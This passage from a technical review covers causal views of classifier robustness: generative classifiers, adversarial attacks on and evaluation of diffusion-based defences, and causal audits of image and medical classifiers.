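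The method is also very slow, and Li and colleagues call the amount of computation it currently needs "impractically high". They used 100 noise samples per label, so an image with two possible labels needs 200 passes through the network, while an ordinary classifier needs one. For the 62 classes in FMoW, the first stage alone needs 6,200 passes.

### Causal direction or all the features

With perfect models, the two kinds of classifier would give identical answers, because Bayes' rule turns a correct P(image | label) into the correct P(label | image). Like the image generators described earlier, a generative classifier learns spurious correlations. Suppose an animal's shape favours "cow" by 1,000 to 1 and the sand under it favours "camel" by 9 to 1. The combined odds are about 111 to 1 for "cow". If the shape is blurred and favours "cow" by only 3 to 1, the combined odds are 3 to 1 for "camel",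 and the classifier answers "camel".

Any advantage must therefore come from how the models learn from limited data. Li and colleagues argue that a discriminative model can stop learning once a shortcut classifies most examples correctly, while a generative model has to account for the whole input. On CivilComments, they found that the training signal from examples that fit the shortcut soon faded for the discriminative model but not for the generative one.

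The generative classifier did better because it models how the features depend on the label, not just because it models all the features. Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict the text and then the label. This model scored 35.4% on the worst group, about the same as one trained to predict only the label (35.7%), while the generative classifier scored 61.4%.

CivilComments is a poor example of a label causing an input. People read the comments and then judged whether they were toxic, so the text caused the recorded label. The generative classifier modelled the opposite direction, from label to text, and still did better on the worst group, so matching the causal direction does not explain its advantage there.

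An analysis of artificial data gives more evidence against the causal explanation. The label y is −1 or +1, and it causes two useful features:

- A core feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- A shortcut, equal to y in 90% of cases and −y in the rest. (Li and colleagues also vary its size.)

About a thousand other features are pure noise. Li and colleagues compared linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative method that fits a normal distribution to each class, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. With σ = 0.15, LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse on both familiar and shifted data.

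This happens because LDA weights each feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. The weights are 2/σ² for the core feature and 1.6/0.36 = 4.4 for the shortcut. The table shows results for unlimited data, when the noise features no longer matter.

| σ | LDA, shortcut weight relative to core | LDA, accuracy when the shortcut misleads | Logistic regression, relative weight | Logistic regression, accuracy when the shortcut misleads |
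|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.02 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 63% | 0.40 | 84% |

LDA depends on the shortcut unless the core feature is reliable. It does worse than logistic regression in the second row because it treats the two-valued shortcut as normally distributed. When σ is small, LDA's advantage is that it learns from few examples. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) describes this as the basic trade-off, in which generative models learn faster but discriminative models have a lower error once they have enough data.

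Li and colleagues found that, with 32 training examples, LDA did better than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data when the noise features were strong, because logistic regression overfitted to them. When the noise features were weak, logistic regression did better on both. At intermediate strengths, logistic regression could do better on familiar data and LDA on shifted data.

The label causes the features in every one of these artificial datasets, yet the better method changes, so the arrow's direction cannot explain which method does better. Learning the relationships between many features and the label better explains the gains on the five benchmarks, at least when the core features are reliable. A causal method would also remove the background's dependence on the label, as Deep CAMA's graph does for M.

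### Adversarial perturbations as a test of the graph

Zhang, Zhang and Li define a valid manipulation as an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z unchanged. Moving a digit fits this definition. They describe adversarial attacks as a special case of valid manipulation. However, they acknowledge that these attacks depend on the label and the classifier under attack, and that their own design excludes them.

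Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, put this dependence into the graph. They add a perturbation E to the natural image X, with

E := the allowed change that maximizes loss(h(X + E; θ), Y)

where h is the classifier and θ its parameters. E therefore has three causes: the image, the label and the classifier's parameters. Clean data correspond to do(E = 0), and an attack is a soft intervention that replaces the equation for E.

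This describes the attack better than an intervention on a natural factor does. Lighting and position can affect a photograph, but they do not normally depend on the parameters of the network that will classify it. The attack adds arrows from the label and the parameters, through E, to the image that the classifier receives. An attack breaks Deep CAMA's assumption that M is independent of the label.

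A linear classifier shows how much the arrow from the parameters matters. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each number by at most 8/255 of its range. If the attacker makes every change as large as allowed and uses the parameters to match its sign to the sign of the weight, the score moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs look equally faint to a person but typically move the score by only 0.017, which is 55 times less.

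Zhang, Gong and colleagues conclude that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they rely on spurious correlations between the label and "style", meaning everything in the image unrelated to its content. Their graph allows such correlations once the image is known, because the image is a collider, but that does not mean every attack exploits them. In the linear example, the attack would work just as well if all the weights were on pixels that show the animal. The training method they derive from the graph closely resembles existing adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images.

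*Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) uses a different graph, which includes a confounding pattern as well as the image and the prediction. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial robustness does not carry over to the natural shifts discussed so far, so success against attacks is weak evidence of robustness to those shifts.

### Generative classifiers under stronger attacks

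A classifier that models images well can still be vulnerable to attack. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) constructs a generative classifier that is almost perfect by the usual measures, yet an attacker can fool it on about half of all inputs by changing them slightly. The model is wrong only in a region that contains very little of the data, but in high dimensions a large share of the data can lie close to such a region, so a small change can move an example into it.

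They also explain why training for likelihood can produce a poor classifier. With ten classes, knowing the label shortens the description of an image by at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, out of roughly 10,000 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. A model can therefore ignore the label and still achieve almost the same likelihood. Their basic model classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and changes to its design and training raised this to 84.0%.

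One attack, designed to fool both the classifier and a detector of unlikely images, never succeeded on MNIST digits and always succeeded on CIFAR-10 photographs. The model assigned low probability to halfway blends of two digits, but it assigned higher probability to blends of two photographs than to real photographs. Robustness on digits, where Deep CAMA had its best results, therefore does not reliably predict robustness on photographs.

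A defence needs testing against *adaptive* attacks, which take its design into account. Chen, Dong and colleagues ran such tests on 512 CIFAR-10 images in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023). Their Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) first adjusts the image slightly to make it more probable overall, then classifies it with a diffusion model. In the table, "pixel changes" alter each colour value by at most 8/255, and "distortions" move parts of the image slightly.

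| Classifier | No attack | Pixel changes | Distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 93.55% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 89.45% |
| Discriminative, adversarially trained on pixel changes | 93.36% | 70.90% | 2.93% |

The first two classifiers both apply Bayes' rule to P(image | label), but their accuracy under pixel changes is 0% and 36%, so modelling the causal direction is not enough to make a classifier robust. Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, found that adversarial training made generative and discriminative classifiers about equally robust to changes of the size used in training, but the generative one was much more robust to larger changes.

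RDC's lead over adversarial training is also uncertain. Its standard version adjusts the image in five steps, and Chen and colleagues could attack it only with approximate gradients because exact ones needed too much memory. With a single step, they could use exact gradients, and RDC scored 69.53%, slightly below the adversarially trained network. The plain diffusion classifier lost no accuracy when attacked with distortions, which may mean that the attack failed to find the harmful ones.

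Chen and colleagues also calculate that an ideal diffusion classifier would be 100% robust. But their ideal model fits the test images as well as the training images, so it has in effect memorized the clean original of every attacked image. The calculation is therefore weak evidence of how robust such a classifier would be on new images.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) explains that RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, excludes those that use randomness or optimization at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them. RDC and Deep CAMA's fine-tuning both use optimization at test time, which is a further reason for caution about their results.

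Evaluations can overestimate the robustness of *purification*, which uses a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Chen and colleagues used a stronger attack to lower the accuracy of one such defence from a published 71.29% to 44.53%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a fall to 16.8% once the evaluation controls for randomness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences because it could not get useful gradients. These studies do not directly test generative classifiers, but RDC's first step is a form of purification, as Chen and colleagues point out.

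*A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) combines Deep CAMA's graph with an ordinary pretrained network. The generative part models both the image and features that the network extracts from it, which solves the problem of low accuracy on photographs. The combined model classified 92.48% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under PGD attacks, its accuracy stayed above 80% at a strength of 0.05 and fell to about 50% at 0.1, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell below 20% even under weaker attacks.

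Zhao and colleagues tested the hybrid only against FGSM and a 30-step version of PGD, so its robustness could shrink under an adaptive attack, as purification's did. The causal graph's role is also doubtful. They train only on clean images with M set to 0, but at test time they sample M from an encoder that this objective never trains, and they describe no later fine-tuning of it. The hybrid may therefore be harder to attack for reasons unrelated to its estimate of the perturbation.

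## Measuring a trained classifier's robustness with a causal graph

A causal graph can also help test a classifier that is already trained, whatever the training method. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before they photograph it. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which these markings, which do not cause cancer, raised the melanoma scores of a certified neural network. The network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly clears, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

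A factor's effect on the true label is therefore a separate question from its effect on the classifier's output. Answering the first question requires biology. For the second, we know the last step exactly, because the network computes its output from the pixels, and anyone with access to the network can change an image and run it again. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) concludes from this that an edited scan need not be clinically plausible to reveal what changes a classifier's answer. We are uncertain how the scene and the camera produce the pixels, so we use the graph to model that step.

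### The effect of each imaging factor

In *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, Drenkow, Paul and colleagues draw a graph of the factors that affect image quality, such as lighting, exposure time, aperture and ISO (the sensor's sensitivity setting). Arrows run between these factors and from them to the image, and from the image to the classifier's prediction. For each factor V, they estimate the average causal effect on accuracy of changing it from v to v′:

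ACE = E[correct | do(V = v′)] − E[correct | do(V = v)]

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Setting V also changes the factors downstream of it, so the result is the total effect of V.

Comparing good and bad photographs directly would give the wrong answer, because imaging factors have common causes. Cameras raise the ISO in dim light, for example, which makes pictures noisier. Suppose a classifier has these accuracies on 1,000 photographs:

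| | Low ISO | High ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% of 450 | 90% of 50 |
| Night | 75% of 50 | 70% of 450 |
| All | 93% of 500 | 72% of 500 |

High ISO seems to lower accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the difference is only 5 points among photographs taken at the same time of day, whether day or night. If time of day is the only confounder, the causal effect is the average of the differences within each group, weighted by the group's share of all photographs. That average is 5 points, and the other 16 come from the darkness.

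With many factors, a table like this would have too many cells. Drenkow and colleagues instead use the graph to choose which factors to adjust for, and train a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict whether the classifier will be right. They then compare the forest's predictions for every image with V set to v and with V set to v′.

To check the estimates, they simulated ten domains. Each had a random graph of five corruptions, such as noise, blur or pixelation, with an even chance of an arrow between any two. They applied the resulting combinations to ImageNet photographs and tested three networks on them. Because they controlled the simulation, they could set each corruption directly and measure its true effect. The estimates were off by an average of 0.76 to 0.91 percentage points, depending on the network.

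The usual robustness test applies one corruption at a time, and its results can be misleading about how a classifier performs when corruptions are combined. The table shows how many points of accuracy the classifier loses under each corruption.

| Corruption and network | Alone | In one simulated domain | In another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise, ResNet50 | 29.1 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Impulse noise, ConvNext-B | 12.4 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
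| Pixelation, ConvNext-B | 9.5 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Pixelation, Swin-B | 9.4 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

When tested alone, impulse noise, which scatters stray black and white pixels, lowers ResNet50's accuracy more than twice as much as ConvNext-B's, but the two drops are about the same in the last column. The opposite happens with pixelation, where two networks that seem equally affected in isolation differ by almost six points in the last column. Part of the reason is probably that if low contrast has already caused a network to misclassify an image, adding noise to that image cannot lower accuracy further.

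The method also seemed to tolerate mistakes in the graph. When Drenkow and colleagues deleted up to four arrows, the average error rose by at most 0.44 points, and adding false arrows made almost no difference. But these random graphs have only about five arrows each, so deleting four removes most of the graph. The confounding in these simulations was probably weak if that had so little effect. By contrast, leaving out the arrow from time of day to ISO in the ISO example would change the estimate from 5 points to 21.

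They applied the same method to programs that divide rendered scenes into objects. Two programs had almost the same average score, 57.8 and 57.5, but the estimated effect of lighting was 12.7 points for one and 3.1 for the other.

### The worst case over a set of interventions

An average effect describes one specified change. Someone who wants a guarantee needs the worst result over all the changes that might plausibly happen. Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, define this as the *interventional robustness* problem. They start from a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents, and add the classifier's answer as another node. The quantity to compute is

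max over N′ in 𝓘 of P_N′(e)

where e is a bad event, such as a false negative, and 𝓘 contains every network N′ that the allowed interventions can produce. The user chooses which variables can change. An intervention may replace the numbers in their tables or also give them new parents.

The screening example can be solved by hand. If only the prevalence can change, the rule "sick if the sign is present" keeps its error rate of 20%. If the table for the sign can change as well, the error rate can reach 100%, because the sign might appear in every healthy person and no sick person.

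The exact answer is hard to compute for larger networks. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is essentially equivalent to MAP inference, finding the most probable values of some variables while summing over the others. Nobody knows an efficient general method for MAP inference, so Wang and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the answer.

For the upper bound, they convert the network and the classifier into a single arithmetic circuit, a diagram of additions and multiplications that yields the probability of the bad event e. Wherever the circuit adds up the possible values of a changeable variable, they take the largest term instead. One pass through the circuit then gives a number that the probability of e cannot exceed under any allowed intervention. This number may be higher than the true maximum, because the choice of largest term can depend on more than the variable's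 parents. For the lower bound, they change one row of one table at a time, keeping each change that makes e more likely, until no single change helps.

The main example is a car insurer's classifier, which uses the customer's age, driving history and car model to predict whether a claim will have high medical costs. The table gives upper bounds for what happens if customers can change certain variables.

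| What customers can change | High cost, predicted low | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Cushioning inside the car | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| Both of these and the car model | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Driving history affects the prediction but not the medical cost. The classifier predicts a low cost for everyone whose driving history is recorded as "none", so a customer who can hide past accidents can always fool it. Cushioning affects the cost but not the prediction, because the classifier has no information about it. The insurer could fix the first weakness by giving driving history less weight, but to fix the second it would need to record information it doesn't currently collect.

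In eight tests on three networks, the two bounds were at most 1.6 percentage points apart, and in four tests they were equal. One test allowed about 10³⁶ interventions, but each algorithm took only a few seconds once the circuit was built. The guarantee assumes that the graph and all the fixed tables are correct. The method also requires discrete variables, and the classifiers tested had 3 to 16 inputs. It could verify a rule that uses a few named features of a scan, but a classifier that takes thousands of pixels as input has far more inputs than any tested.

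### Factors that nobody has named

Both methods need a list of factors. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, learn the factors from images and the classifier's outputs. They train a generator that produces an image from two groups of independent numbers, α and β, and then pass the image to the fixed classifier, which gives an output Ŷ. Training maximizes

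I(α; Ŷ) + λ·D

where D measures how closely the generated images resemble real ones, and λ sets its weight. The first term is the mutual information between α and the output. Mutual information normally measures only correlation. Here nothing causes α and it is independent of β, so observing a value of α and setting it have the same effect on the output. The mutual information then equals the *information flow*, a measure of causal influence.

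Information flow can detect effects that a comparison of two values misses. Suppose a classifier reports a tumour only at medium brightness, and dark, medium and bright scans are equally common. Changing a scan from dark to bright doesn't affect the output, but the information flow from brightness is 0.92 bits. Information flow can also miss effects that depend on another factor. The earlier classifier answers "cow" for grass with a black border and for sand without one. Replacing the ground changes every answer, but the information flow from the ground alone is zero. Holding the border fixed raises it to 1 bit if grass and sand are equally common. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues discuss a variant of information flow that holds other factors fixed in this way.

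One test of the method used a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, with one α and seven βs. Varying α opened and closed the loops that distinguish the two digits. Varying the βs changed the thickness and slant of the strokes without affecting the network's answer. For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, randomizing an α factor clearly lowered accuracy, while randomizing a β factor hardly changed it.

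These results describe the classifier, not the clothes or digits it classifies. If a network recognizes cows by horns and grass together, a single α might control both, and the training objective would not separate them. A person still has to look at the generated images and decide whether the classifier should be using the features that change. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also acknowledge that the causal interpretation depends on their modelling choices.

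### Where shifts enter a medical graph

Medical imaging has used causal graphs to plan such tests for several years. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker place a patient's true anatomy between the disease and the image. They then name each kind of shift after the part of the process that changes:

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | P(anatomy) | Older patients |
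| Prevalence | P(disease) | More sick people in the sample |
| Manifestation | P(anatomy given disease) | The disease affects the body differently |
| Acquisition | P(image given anatomy) | A different scanner |
| Annotation | P(label given image) | A different grading scale |

The remedy also depends on what changed. A known change in prevalence calls for reweighting, while a change in annotation may require experts to label the images again. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a program for predicting sepsis fails at a second hospital. Its developers reweight the data because the inputs have a different distribution, but this barely helps. The hospitals use different monitors, so the developers need to calibrate the measurements instead.

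A drop in accuracy does not show which part of the data-generating process changed. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) discusses evidence that a classifier misses disease more often in some groups of patients. Differences in population, prevalence or annotation could each explain such a result. If physicians have underdiagnosed a group, some of the test labels are also wrong, which makes it hard to tell whether the classifier is biased at all.

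Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) add in *No Fair Lunch* that the same statistical pattern can require opposite responses. Age predicts Alzheimer's disease because it is a real risk factor, so a classifier of brain scans should use signs of age. Race might predict skin biopsy results in a dataset only because some groups have less access to a clinic, in which case a classifier should ignore race.

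### A worked graph for skin lesions

Butler and colleagues divide the design of a medical classifier into four stages: define the problem, draw the graph, check which solutions are feasible, and choose a deployment strategy. One of their cases is the skin markings from the start of this section. With the classifier's score added at the end, the graph is

- disease → skin appearance → image → score
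- disease → biopsy result
- skin appearance → markings → image
- clinic → markings

The clinic and the biopsy result may also correlate, because clinics differ in which patients they refer for a biopsy. The path through skin appearance should be stable across clinics, but the path through markings is unstable because each clinic has its own marking habits.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much the markings raise the score. Comparing marked and unmarked lesions would exaggerate the effect, because doctors mark lesions that look suspicious, and those would score higher anyway. By d-separation, adjusting for skin appearance is enough to remove this bias. If the auditor measures accuracy instead of the score, they also need to know each lesion's clinic and adjust for it, because the clinic is associated with both the markings and the biopsy result that determines whether the classifier is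 right.

Nobody has a complete record of skin appearance. The auditor can avoid needing one by removing the markings from a photograph and running the classifier again, because this leaves the lesion unchanged. Butler and colleagues recommend such edits for checking a classifier and for producing training images without markings. They suggest training for invariance instead if several clinics with different habits contribute data.

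### Audits with generated medical images

Rahman and colleagues audited melanoma classifiers with a diffusion model that has a control for each of seven features from a clinical checklist, such as pigmentation or blood vessels. Moving one control from 0 to 1 should add its feature to a lesion and leave the rest unchanged. They then measured how each classifier's score changed.

Unusually, they also tested the audit itself. They trained classifiers to detect a single feature, so they knew what the audit should find. The first version of this test failed for a feature called blue-whitish veil. Very few images had it, and the images chosen to represent it differed from the others more in blood vessels (1.22 standard deviations) than in veil (0.33). According to the audit, this classifier responded mainly to blood vessels and pigmentation, which may well have been correct. When they matched the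 training images on the other six features, the audit found the right feature for all 16 classifiers, which covered four features. A popular method that examines the network's internal activations found the right feature for 11.

Adding pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 21 classifiers trained on two large collections. Which feature was responsible is less clear, because the pigmentation control increased veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation itself by only 3.2.

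Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, generate 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages, while trying to keep everything else about the patient the same. They report a classifier's average loss over these versions and its highest loss on any of them. To test these measures, they biased a classifier by adding 1 to its log-odds of disease for every woman. Its loss on the original images hardly changed (from 0.444 to 0.443), but its average loss over the generated versions rose from 0.594 to 0.771.

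The method also helps with rare groups. If 100 of 10,000 test patients belong to a group, an ordinary estimate of the average prediction for that group uses 100 images. The generator can produce an image of each of the 10,000 patients as if they belonged to the group, which reduces the random error. It does not reduce systematic errors, such as a generator that makes every edited lung look slightly sicker. Even the unbiased classifier's loss rose from 0.444 on real images to 0.594 on generated ones, and it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase comes from flaws in the generated images. Ibrahim and colleagues say that their measures should supplement tests on external data.

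### Limits of observational images

Audits that use real photographs need a record of every factor they must adjust for. Cameras store settings such as ISO and exposure time, but publishers of image collections often remove them. Drenkow and colleagues used simulated images for this reason, so their error figures do not show how well the method works on real photographs.

The data must also contain the right combinations of factors, a condition known as *overlap*. Every value of the factor under study must have some chance of occurring at every combination of the adjustment variables that occurs:

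P(V = v | W = w) > 0

Suppose the camera in the ISO example always used low ISO by day and high ISO by night. Accuracy would be 95% in one group and 70% in the other, and no analysis could determine how much of the 25-point gap came from noise and how much from darkness. A random forest would still return an estimate, with no indication that it was a guess. Limited overlap can also prevent a test. When Rahman and colleagues repeated their test with labels from another network, they found only 37 matched pairs for one of the four features, fewer than the 50 their rule required, so they could not test it.

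Hidden confounders are harder to notice because the data may look complete. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed more than 82 studies and found that many methods assume *ignorability*: after adjusting for the recorded variables, any remaining association between a factor such as scanner type and the outcome is due to that factor's own effects. They list hidden confounders and uncertain graphs as open problems, and note that most studies report only measures such as accuracy, which do not test causal claims.

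A causal graph implies independencies between variables, and data that violate them count against the graph. *CauSec* (2026), a method for studying software analysis tools, also replaces the real factor with a placebo, which should have no effect, and repeats the estimate on random subsets of the data. But in the ISO example, an analyst with no record of the time of day would get an estimate four times too large, and it would still pass the placebo and subset tests. A random placebo would show an effect near zero, and large random subsets would all give about 21 points.

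A direct experiment is better where one is possible. An auditor can photograph the same scene at both ISO settings with a camera on a tripod, or have a clinic photograph the same mole before and after marking it. The two pictures in each pair share the lighting, the subject and any unrecorded confounders. The auditor can't change a patient's age from 40 to 70 in this way, so testing the effect of age still requires a graph or a generator.
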